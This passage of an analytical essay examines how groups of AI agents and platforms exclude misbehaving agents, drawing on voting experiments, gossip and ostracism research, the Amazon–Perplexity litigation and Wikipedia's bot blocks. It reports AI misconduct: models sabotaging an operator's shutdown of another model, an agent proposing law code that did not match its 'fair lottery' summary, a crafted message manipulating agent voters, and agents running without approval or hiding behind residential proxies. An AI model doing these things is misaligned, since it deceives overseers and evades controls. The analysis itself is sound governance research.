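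Temporary exclusion may also lead victims to report more offences than they would if exclusion were permanent. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, show that a victim may prefer to start shirking rather than report the offence truthfully. If ostracism is permanent, this temptation is so strong that members can cooperate no more than if each pair had to enforce its own agreements. Forgiving offenders makes more cooperation possible.

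### What changes when the members are AI agents

The calculations about shares apply to AI agents as much as to people, because members who divide a pot gain by removing any below-average contributor. The findings about networks apply only where agents depend on each other for introductions. An agent that can look up every other agent in a public directory doesn't need a neighbour to pass on its requests, so only a refusal by the agent it contacts will stop it.

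Gossip in the simulation reached only the agents between the victim and the violator, but software can copy a list of known violators to thousands of AI agents with almost no effort. Operators could have their agents check such a list by default, so that passive members would become enforcers and violators could no longer take refuge with them. But a false entry would spread just as easily and could cut an honest agent off from everyone at once. Entries should therefore include evidence and, like the exclusions in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment, expire.

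Gossip also works only if members can recognise an offender when they meet it again. Feinberg and colleagues gave each participant a code letter that stayed the same throughout each game. An AI agent that can change its name escapes both the gossip and the vote, as it does a host's ban.

It is less clear whether AI agents would reform. People remember that a group excluded them, and Feinberg and colleagues cite research that links exclusion to brain activity resembling the response to physical pain. An AI agent may not notice that others have stopped answering, or may mistake their silence for a technical fault. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' marketplace hardly reacted to lost sales until they received a note with an instruction to reconsider what they were doing. Agents that shun another agent should probably tell it and its operator what it did wrong and when they will deal with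 it again.

A system also cannot count on AI agents to be annoyed by free riders. In an experiment by Kamei and Putterman (2015), most people who had cooperated paid to report a partner who had not, although they gained nothing by it. An agent told only to maximise its operator's earnings would have no reason to do this. An operator could instruct its agent to refuse to deal with known violators even at a small loss, and this might be more reliable than human anger. But each operator would rather have the others bear the loss, so the free-rider problem would remain.

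The drop in the last period could be more serious for AI agents than for people, since many agents exist only for a single task and may know when it will end. An agent about to finish its task loses nothing if others refuse to deal with it afterward. Its partners could split the work into small parts and pay for each as they receive it, so that the agent has little to gain by cheating on the last one.

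## Will AI agents vote to remove a member of their own group?

The students who could vote to expel free riders did so, even though each vote for a successful expulsion cost them money. Researchers have mostly asked AI agents the harder question of whether to remove a member that has done nothing wrong. The agents usually refused when the ballot named the member. They were much more willing to pass a general rule that might remove somebody later. A short note in their instructions could reverse most of their votes.

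### A lake that can't feed everyone

The fullest test is Rehm's variant of the fishery, in which five agents write their own laws and each needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if these run out, it starves and leaves the game for good. The game lasts up to 12 rounds. As in the original fishery, the stock doubles each round up to the lake's capacity, which starts at 100 and, in two of the three versions, later falls.

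| Version | Final capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Catch that five agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Strain | 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | 56 | 28 | 35 |

Under strain, all five members can narrowly survive if they save enough of the early surplus, but under fatal scarcity they can all survive only if the group has resources from outside the lake.

Each round, the agents discuss the situation and may each propose a law that limits catches, moves savings between members or removes a member. Software tests every proposal on a copy of the game and returns faulty ones to the agents that proposed them. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of each law and a list of its immediate effects, including the name of anyone it would remove. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round.

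Rehm played 40 games under each condition, five with each of eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and two models each from the GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral families. None is among the strongest models of late 2026. A group succeeded if it completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving, not counting members it removed on purpose. Under abundance, the power to make laws raised the success rate from 52.5 to 75 percent, but this difference could be due to chance after allowing for the number of comparisons Rehm made. Under strain, the rate was 5 percent with or without laws. Under fatal scarcity, it rose only from zero to one game in 40.

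The agents often thought of removing members. They just didn't pass the laws. The table covers all three versions of the game.

| Type of law | Share of 2,171 proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile that would happen only later, if at all | 4.5% | 7.1% |

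Voters had good reason to reject many of the exile laws. A quarter of those that named someone to remove came from games in which the lake could feed everyone. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 would have removed at least two members, although a full lake could support four. Only one of these 91 passed, but so did only one of the other 27, so excessive proposals don't fully explain the refusals. Members facing removal voted yes 6 percent of the time, and members who would have stayed voted yes only 18 percent of the time.

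The only large removal that passed also produced the only success under fatal scarcity. A Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed a law that removed four of the five members, including itself, and three of those four voted for it. The surviving group was therefore a single agent, on a lake that could have fed four. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked members by how long they had been in the game. All five had started together, so the code kept the first agent on its list. The voters saw a summary and the names, but not the code, so they couldn't have discovered this.

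### What helped the group survive

Rehm changed one condition at a time to see what would help under fatal scarcity. When the agents could reason at length before proposing and voting, 11 of 40 groups succeeded, all by removing members. The agents approved 13 percent of the exile laws that named a victim and 56 percent of those that postponed the removal.

Giving groups a shared treasury of 100 units at the start also led to 11 successes, but in ten of them all five members survived. Exile proposals fell from 147 to 49, and proposals that named a member to exile fell from 118 to 15. Five agents on the shrunken lake are short by 7 units a round, so the treasury could cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. Most groups still failed because they had to write and pass a law to share out the treasury.

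Giving one agent the power to enact laws alone was less useful. That agent enacted every exile proposal, but only 6 of 40 groups succeeded. These groups also passed fewer laws of all kinds, so the result doesn't show whether the problem was having a single ruler or having one that did too little. The timing of a removal may also matter. All seven groups that first removed a member by round three succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until round seven or later. However, the groups that acted early may have been in better shape to begin with.

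### The same removal, now or later

To find out why some exile laws passed, Rehm took one that a group had adopted and put altered versions to new voters. When the stock fell to a certain level, the law cut everyone's catch to the minimum and removed any agent that couldn't survive on it. Rehm changed the level so that the removal would happen either at once, with the victim's name on the ballot, or only in a future crisis. Voters approved the immediate removal 8 percent of the time and the delayed one 55 percent.

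The voters usually understood what they were approving. In two thirds of the votes on the delayed version, the voter mentioned the removal when giving its reasons. When voters saw the full code instead of the summary, approval of both versions fell, to 4 and 35 percent, but a large gap remained.

A follow-up separated the effect of the name from that of the delay.

| | Removes a peer, no name shown | Removes a peer, name shown | Removes the voter, no name shown | Removes the voter, name shown |
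|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 16.0% | 14.8% | 14.0% | 3.8% |
| Later | 56.1% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 15.3% |

Showing a name made little difference on average unless it was the voter's own. Delay made removal more acceptable in every column, although this may be partly reasonable, because a law that delays removal is also milder when the crisis may never come. Across Rehm's games, a removal followed only 24 of the 66 exile laws that passed without naming anyone on the ballot, compared with 28 of the 31 that named someone.

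A rule such as "three confirmed violations lead to expulsion" is a delayed removal of this kind. Rehm's figures suggest that agents might well adopt such a rule in advance and judge it fairly impartially, since approval hardly depended on whether the voter or a peer would be removed. If the host instead waits until an agent has broken the rules three times before calling a vote, the accused and its friends know which agent would be expelled.

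### Notes that change the vote

In a third experiment, Rehm placed different notes at the start of the voters' instructions while keeping the situation and the law fixed. The law removed one named agent immediately. The table averages results over the three versions of the lake, with and without extended reasoning.

| Added note | Approve removing a peer | Approve own removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% |
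| The removed agent will do well elsewhere | 51.2% | 21.2% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 7.9% |
| Removal requires a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Members have a duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% |
| Members should put their own survival first | 62.9% | 0.8% |

Under fatal scarcity alone, agents accepted their own removal in 34 percent of cases without a note, 91 percent with the note on duty and 2.5 percent with the note on survival. Rehm describes this as the effect of a single sentence, but each note has four sentences. The note on duty also calls such sacrifices a virtue and promises that they will be rewarded, so it is closer to an instruction than a hint. The result is still relevant to open systems, where each operator writes its own agent's instructions. An operator could use a few lines that the host never sees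 to make its agent almost impossible to persuade to leave and more willing to remove others.

A note requiring a violation, evidence and a warning cut approval of removing a peer by 28 points, while telling agents that the peer would not survive cut it by only 10. Rehm concludes that due process deters agents more than a peer's death does. A simpler explanation is that the note stated a rule and the law plainly broke it. Nobody had committed a violation, so a voter that followed the rule would always have voted no. More worryingly, agents still approved the removal in 22.5 percent of cases.

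Extended reasoning may help with this. In seven models under fatal scarcity, it raised approval from 34 to 53 votes out of 70 without a note, but lowered it from 30 to 18 when the note required a violation. The decrease is uncertain because the models differed a lot.

All these removals were a response to scarcity, not to wrongdoing, so they can't show how agents would vote on a member that had repeatedly overfished. Some of the agents' reluctance was probably a sensible objection to punishing the innocent. Rehm could test this fairly easily by adding a record of violations and warnings to the same ballot. For now, the evidence on how agents treat guilty members is indirect. The language models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game preferred rewarding members to punishing them, and other research that Rehm cites has found models sabotaging an operator's attempt to shut down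 another model.

### When agents have to name someone

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, describes a game in which each agent must name another to remove every round. A removal takes about two thirds of the votes. In one version, 12 agents, three from each of four model families, have 20 rounds to reduce their number to three, although none of them has done anything wrong.

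Groups of 12 agents succeeded 82.5 percent of the time when the agents did not know which model family the others belonged to, and 50 percent of the time when they did. Del Giudice and colleagues identified voting blocs by looking at which agents adopted each other's proposed votes. They then scored how closely the blocs matched the model families, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With families of equal size, the score was 0.05 when agents did not know each other's families and 0.62 when they did.

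The agents were following the labels rather than any hidden similarity between models. When the researchers gave every agent a false family name, the blocs matched the false names with a score of 0.58 and the true families with a score of 0.03. Blocs also formed around colour labels such as teal and coral. In one run, a GPT model that the researchers had labelled "Gemma" proposed removing an agent labelled "GPT" first, so that the GPT faction would drop to two members while the others kept three.

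The rules of the game may have encouraged factions. The number of survivors equaled the size of the smallest family, and the instructions didn't specify whether an agent voted out would share in the win. An agent trying to stay would need allies, and a shared label is an obvious way to find them. The same models also formed blocs when they elected a leader, but weaker ones. All the models in this study are small, and they had no misconduct on which to base their votes.

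Here the factions mostly caused deadlock, because no family could reach two thirds alone. They could be more dangerous in a less balanced system. If 8 of 12 agents had the same label and voted together, they could remove the other four one at a time.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents while the host keeps a record. This fits well with the earlier suggestion to choose judges built on different models, since a host can mix models without telling the judges. Hiding operators' names from voters might prevent the same kind of blocs, though this experiment did not test that.

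### How agents treat a member that did wrong

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides some evidence about guilty members. Chen placed agents in groups with arbitrary names, let them share points for ten rounds, and then varied what they saw. The main experiments used 15 OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, and Chen repeated some experiments on three Claude models. Agents could not vote to expel anyone, but they could give a member no points, which resembles ostracism.

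The stronger models, at least, gave more weight to an agent's record than to its group. When a member of their own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group's member. The labels were hidden in this test. Showing them moved some mid-sized models back towards their own group, which is another reason to hide labels from voters.

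In one scenario, two members of the agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along. Afterwards, on 14 of the 15 models, the agent gave the offenders about 0 of 10 points. With the stronger models, this hardly changed over the next 15 rounds, even if the offenders apologised or returned what they had taken.

Chen also measured how strongly the victim identified with its group, on a scale from −6 to +6. The table shows the scores for four of the models 15 rounds after the mistreatment ended.

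| Model | No response | Apology | Points returned | Public reprimand by the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 | +1.0 | +2.5 | +3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |

A public reprimand by the rest of the group worked best on 14 of the 15 models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, victims later favoured their own group over the other by 9.3 points out of 10 after a reprimand, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 after no response. Chen's explanation is that agents copy what they see their group do, and a reprimand shows them that the group doesn't accept such conduct.

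A group that ignores misconduct may lose the victim instead of the offender. On 14 of the 15 models, between 92 and 100 percent of victims moved to another group when they could do so by giving up 3 of their 10 points. A reprimand takes little effort, so a host could reasonably combine one with a warning or a fine, but it won't get the victims to deal with the offender again. If an agent returns from a suspension and the others still refuse to deal with it, the host has in effect expelled it.

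The group's opinion can also protect an offender. In another scenario, a member was caught cheating, and nearly every agent on 14 of the 15 models gave up a point to disavow the member publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share that did so fell to 44 percent for GPT-4.1, 42 percent for GPT-4o and 8 percent for o3. The newest Claude models in the study rarely gave up a point to disavow a cheater in the first place (12 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and never for Opus 5.5), so a host can't assume agents from different developers will react alike.

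### Leaving the decision to agents

Extra voters add little protection if they all judge alike, as copies of one model may. In Rehm's third experiment, when Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 voted without extended reasoning, each gave the same answer every time Rehm repeated a ballot.

High approval may also be weak evidence that agents judged a proposal on its merits. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* (2026) describes simulated towns of ten agents, where proposals needed 70 percent support to pass. In a town run entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of the votes were in favour. The company calls this a rubber stamp, although the proposals may have been sensible. The agents rarely dissented even though the platform's founding constitution, which the paper reproduces, requires them to use independent judgment when voting.

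Even an agent's consent to its own removal is weak evidence that the removal is justified. After governance and relationships had broken down in one of these towns, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In a diary entry quoted by Emergence AI, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". This is a single case, but Rehm's note on duty had a similar effect on far more agents.

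Voters can also be manipulated. In a small additional test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve removing a member from a lake with plenty of fish. The most effective message was written as an official correction and claimed that the lake was failing and that the member had agreed to leave and would receive support. Approval rose from 3 to 37 votes out of 40. Rehm tested only one small model, but a member trying to remove a competitor could attempt the same. A host should therefore give voters the evidence directly and tell them to disregard other members' claims about it.

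For these reasons, a host should probably let agents help write the rules for expulsion but not decide individual cases by a simple vote. The agents could approve a rule before anyone knows whom it will affect, and the host could check that the rule's code matches its summary. In each case, the host would confirm the violations and then apply the rule. A host that still wants the members' judgment could present the case to different models, without names or labels and in two different wordings, and go ahead only if both wordings lead to the same result.

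## How do websites and platforms decide which AI agents to allow?

On most commercial platforms, the company that owns the site writes the rules, decides who has broken them and enforces the penalties, and agents have no vote. Since 2025, several large companies have used this power against agents that act for the companies' own customers. The customer operates such an agent, but a developer, such as Perplexity or Meta, built it and often runs part of it. Most of these disputes are about whether an agent needs the site owner's permission as well as the customer's.

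### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. A user can ask Comet's built-in agent, the Assistant, to find and buy something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon had told the company that it would not allow Perplexity's agents in its store. Amazon's main objection after the release was that Comet did not identify itself. A browser can use a short text called a user-agent string to signal to a website that an agent is active, but Perplexity chose not to do this. According to PPC Land, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that evaded it within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity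 deliberately changed the string to get past the block.

In October 2025, a lawyer for Amazon sent Perplexity a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accusing the company of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Perplexity replied publicly that its AI browser, Comet, acts for users who have given it access to their own accounts, so it has the same permissions as they do.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' Amazon accounts until the case was decided. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet* quotes the judge's finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, an agent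 needs permission from both the user and the site. According to Mondaq, Chesney relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through Facebook after a similar demand to stop.

The appeals court suspended this order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026). The anti-hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. They also found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The browser on the user's machine requests each page from Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and return instructions. The user therefore accessed Amazon, with Comet's help. In the Power Ventures case, the court had assumed access without discussing it.

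The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. The digital rights group EFF, which had submitted a brief to the court, called the result legally and technically correct.

The ruling doesn't give agents a right to enter a website. Smith wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. The court also didn't decide what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers.

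Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes Amazon as calling Comet "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

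At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge then dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed, as *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* reported on 1 December (Eslinger, 2026). The August ruling depended on how Comet worked on a user's own machine, so a version that works differently could lead to a different result.

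### Amazon and Muse

Meta launched its agent Muse on 8 September 2026, and within a week it was the most popular free app on Apple's US App Store. Muse can handle email, fill out forms and shop. Amazon asked Meta to stop Muse from using Amazon's store. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September. Users then saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use.

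Amazon's reasons were that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. According to Constantin, Amazon also accused Muse of scraping account data and bypassing the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

Meta had already said that Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* describes further safeguards, such as asking the user to confirm sensitive actions and requiring a second agent, Sentinel, to approve anything Muse sends online. These measures may protect customers well, but they don't help Amazon tell whether it is dealing with a customer or an agent.

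Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity had compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout. Both comparisons are partly right. A shopping agent places the customer's order through their own account, much as a browser does. But it may also choose between products, and a developer with millions of users could steer many sales to sellers it prefers. This gives a shop more reason to want a say over which agents its customers use than over which browsers they use.

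Amazon did not need a court order to block Muse because it controls its own site. This form of control, called regimentation, works only while Amazon can recognise the agent. It also affects every Muse user, including those whose agents have done nothing objectionable. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

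### Banks that let agents read but not pay

An agent's mistake can cost more at a bank than in a shop, because a customer can return a wrong purchase but may never recover a wrong transfer. In October 2026, several large US banks announced restrictions on outside agents. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes four banks' rules. The table adds Bank of America, whose plans appear in IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

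| Bank | Can an outside agent read account data? | Can it move money? |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Yes, through approved data connections | No |
| Citigroup | To a limited extent, through approved data connections | No |
| Charles Schwab | Planned, through controlled connections | No |
| Bank of America | Restricted | Only if a human authorises it (planned) |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, at the customer's risk | Yes, at the customer's risk |

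The banks' best argument is that an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks just like the customer and can do everything the customer can. A data connection, such as the one run by the company Plaid, lets the bank limit the agent to reading balances. The agent can still help with budgeting, and an error or a hijacking can't empty the account, although it could expose private information.

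Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, justified the ban by warning that there could be thousands of "rogue agents". There is little evidence so far that such agents have caused losses. The news site Axios reported that some agents had contacted bank call centres or seemed to exceed their instructions, but IBTimes UK points out that these reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers. Schwab's chief executive said his firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts by agents to move money each week, which is not many for a large broker. But a bank doesn't have to wait for losses before acting, because a single transfer could do serious damage before anyone noticed.

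Wells Fargo allows outside agents but makes customers responsible for them. Under terms that took effect on 24 November, the bank treats every transaction by an agent as authorised by the customer, accepts no duty to monitor agents and can end their access at any time. JPMorgan will apply a similar authorisation rule from January 2027, even though it blocks agents from making payments.

Such terms give customers a reason to choose a careful agent, but few customers can judge how careful an agent is. The terms also weaken the bank's reason to look for mistakes. Suppose agents' mistakes cost each customer an average of 20 a year, and a check that costs the bank 1 per customer would prevent nine tenths of that loss. The check would save each customer an average of 18, but a bank that bears none of the loss would gain only a better reputation.

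Requiring human confirmation is a compromise between these policies. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, said that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account. Muse already asks its users for confirmation, but a bank that relied on this would have to trust Meta's software. A code sent by email would be weak evidence that a human had approved the payment, because the agent may be able to read the customer's email. The bank would do better to ask for confirmation in its own app, using a step the agent can't complete, such as a fingerprint check.

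A host can also charge agents for access. JPMorgan had earlier moved to charge Plaid and similar companies for customer data, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Suppose an agent's visit costs a website 0.50 in lost advertising and is worth 2 to the user. With a fee of 1, the website gains 0.50 and the user gains 1, while under a ban neither gains anything. The airline Delta and the review site Yelp have shut agents out, according to National Law Review. If a site's main worry is lost revenue, a fee could serve both the site and its users better than a ban, unless the site also offers a competing agent and sets the fee high enough to keep rivals away.

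### Blocked for skipping the approval process

Wikipedia admits automated editors one task at a time. Its bot policy requires a bot's operator to describe each task and show that other editors support it. A group of experienced volunteers then usually approves a short, monitored trial. Any administrator may block an unapproved bot at once. The policy quotes an editor who compares running one to driving without a licence, which can get you into trouble "even if your driving skills are fine". Each bot also needs its own clearly named account, and its operator has to repair any damage it causes.

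An AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026 without the required bot approval. It researched and wrote new articles on its own, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Wikipedia blocked it indefinitely for running unapproved bot scripts, after editors discussed the case at length on the account's talk page. Gizmodo reports that the agent acknowledged on its blog on 12 March that it had not applied for approval and that the block was in line with Wikipedia's policies. It also published posts criticising the editors involved.

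Lack of approval was enough to justify a block, regardless of the articles' quality. Judging the work first would take too much volunteer time. Wikipedia's policy normally limits bots to 20 edits a minute, or 28,800 a day. If checking each edit took one minute, a day's output at that rate would occupy 60 volunteers for eight hours each. Reviewing a bot in advance takes less work because its operator can describe the task once and run a small trial.

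The procedure is fair to good agents only if they have a realistic chance of approval. Later in March, Wikipedia tightened its rules on text written by language models. According to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, the earlier guideline only prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. The new one allows editors to use a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. It also makes an exception for translations. An agent that writes articles would now have little chance of approval, so the objection is to the kind of work it does, not just to its lack of approval.

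### Why an agent might hide

TomWikiAssist was open about being an AI agent, and The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that it even volunteered its operator's full name. This was awkward for the editors because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing users' real identities and they could not be sure the name was right. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and routed its traffic through home internet connections, known as residential proxies, to make its account harder to trace. Wikipedia blocked both, but agents that hide their origin this way are much harder to catch.

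A host encourages agents to hide if it asks them to identify themselves and then blocks those that do. Suppose an agent gains 10 from each successful visit. If the host blocks every agent that identifies itself and catches half of those that don't, an agent gains an average of 5 per attempt by hiding and nothing by identifying itself. If the host instead admitted identified agents on terms that left them 6 per visit, they would gain more by identifying themselves. The same reasoning applies to Comet, because the user-agent string that Amazon wanted would also have let Amazon block it. A signed identity would make an agent easier to recognise, but its developer would still need a reason to use one.

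### When the host is also a competitor

Amazon has commercial reasons to exclude other companies' shopping agents. It earns money from sponsored products, which The Decoder notes could lose value if agents do the shopping. It also offers its own agents, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. But Amazon also profits from AI companies, since Perplexity has committed to spending hundreds of millions of dollars on Amazon's cloud services.

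Amazon argued in court that its own shopping agent differs from Perplexity's, according to Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (2026). It also says that its agent identifies itself when shopping on other companies' websites and lets brands opt out. This is a fairly good argument, because it means Amazon follows the rules it wants others to follow. It would be more convincing if Amazon admitted a rival agent that identified itself and met published security standards. If Amazon refused such an agent, its motive would more likely be to protect its advertising and its own agents than to protect security.

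The appeals court was not persuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but Smith found only weak evidence that Amazon risked losing customers or goodwill as a result. Only one of the security risks in an Amazon expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Users have also raised concerns about Comet's handling of data. According to Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, users sued Perplexity in November 2026, alleging that it collected the full addresses of pages they visited even after they had switched off access to their browsing history.

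Banks have a financial conflict of interest in deciding which agents to allow. National Law Review cites a warning by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that agents could automatically move money from accounts paying about 0.1 percent to alternatives paying 3.3 to 5 percent. A customer who moved $10,000 would gain $320 to $490 a year, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds. One estimate of the potential cost to banks is $47 billion a year.

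JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn a higher return. This is much of what customers might want from an outside agent. The bank has a legitimate reason to treat Smart Cash differently from outside agents, because it can test its own tool and control what it does. With its own tool, the bank also keeps control over where the money may go.

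Human confirmation could help show whether a bank restricts agents for security or to keep deposits. It would prevent most unwanted transfers while still letting an agent suggest moving savings to another bank. A bank that accepted confirmed transfers would make it easier for deposits to leave but would lose little security. JPMorgan has set no timeline for allowing agents to act in accounts, but the safeguards are still under development, so it is too early to infer much from this.

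A platform can ban an agent for reasons other than self-interest. Wikipedia carries no advertising and sells no competing agent, yet it blocked TomWikiAssist. Its procedure is distinctive because anyone can read the conditions for approval, follow the discussion of a request and see why the volunteers refused it. A company that competes with the agents it judges needs this openness more than Wikipedia does, because its customers can't otherwise tell whether it is protecting them or its own revenue.

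## When is exclusion justified?

Amazon and Wikipedia could block AI agents because they control their own sites. But a host that can exclude an agent may still be wrong to do so. Philosophers have long discussed when a group may exclude people, such as promise-breakers, intolerant believers and immigrants. Their arguments only partly fit AI agents, because an agent usually acts for someone else, who often bears the loss when a host excludes it.

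### Agents that break agreements

Thomas Hobbes gave an early argument for exclusion in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive alone in a dangerous world. A group that accepted or kept someone who openly held the Foole's view would be making a mistake, and nobody can sensibly rely on other people's mistakes. A few promise-breakers may be lucky, but Hobbes thinks this doesn't make their choice reasonable.

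Hobbes replies to the Foole that someone who breaks agreements can't count on other people's mistakes to keep him in the group, and will perish outside it. For an AI agent, those mistakes can be quite predictable. If new names are free, an expelled agent knows that the group will fail to recognise it. It can also often work in another marketplace, so it doesn't perish outside the group. Hobbes's reply therefore works for AI agents only if identities last and the agent or its operator has something to lose.

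Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, answers the Foole more exactly. He compares a *straightforward maximizer*, which always does what benefits it most, with a *constrained maximizer*, which keeps fair agreements even when breaking them would benefit it more. Constrained maximizers cooperate with each other and avoid straightforward maximizers. Gauthier argues that constrained maximizers do better overall if there are enough of them and they can usually tell the two kinds apart.

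The payoffs from the earlier fishing table show how good their recognition has to be. Suppose agents meet at random and a share *q* of them is constrained. Two constrained agents recognise each other with probability *r* and then earn 3 each. A constrained agent mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind with probability *e*, and then earns 0 while the other earns 5. In all other meetings, both earn 1. Being constrained pays better when

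*r*/*e* > (1 + 3*q*)/(2*q*).

If half the agents are constrained and they recognise each other 90 percent of the time, they can tolerate misjudging up to 36 percent of the straightforward agents. If only a tenth are constrained, the limit is about 14 percent.

Agents that keep agreements and agents that don't can have the same objective, such as catching as much fish as possible. Gauthier's argument therefore gives a host a reason to exclude agents that won't keep agreements, but not to exclude agents just because they want the same things as others.

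Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objects that people would benefit even more from seeming trustworthy and breaking promises in secret. Gauthier had answered that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably. Parfit replies that this shows, at most, that people benefit from being trustworthy while negotiating. Someone who could stop being trustworthy for just long enough to break a promise would do better still.

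Few people can change their character temporarily, but an operator can change an agent's by editing its instructions after the deal. Parfit's objection is therefore stronger for AI agents than for people. A host can't rely on how trustworthy an agent seemed during the negotiation, so it should withhold payment until the agent has done its part.

Hobbes also says that a just person's character doesn't become unjust through one or a few wrongs committed in sudden passion. Likewise, one violation is weak evidence that an agent will keep breaking rules. But Hobbes would, as a last resort, cast out a member who clings to things that he doesn't need and others do, if nobody can correct him. At the lake, this might be a company that holds several mooring places it never uses while others have none.

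### Agents that threaten the system itself

An agent whose objective is for a shared system to fail is a little like a political party that would abolish elections if it won. Rawls (1999) discusses such cases in *A Theory of Justice*, using the example of an intolerant religious sect. He argues that the sect can't complain if others refuse to tolerate it, because a complaint appeals to a principle that both sides accept. Even so, he argues, others may limit the sect's freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and that of free institutions are in danger.

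Rawls would limit freedom of conscience only when evidence that everyone can accept shows that harm is reasonably certain or imminent. He criticises Rousseau, who would not have tolerated religions that deny salvation to outsiders. Rousseau thought people could not live in peace with neighbours they believed to be damned, but experience proved him wrong. A host might make the same mistake if it excluded an agent because of a theory about how the agent's goal must eventually make it behave.

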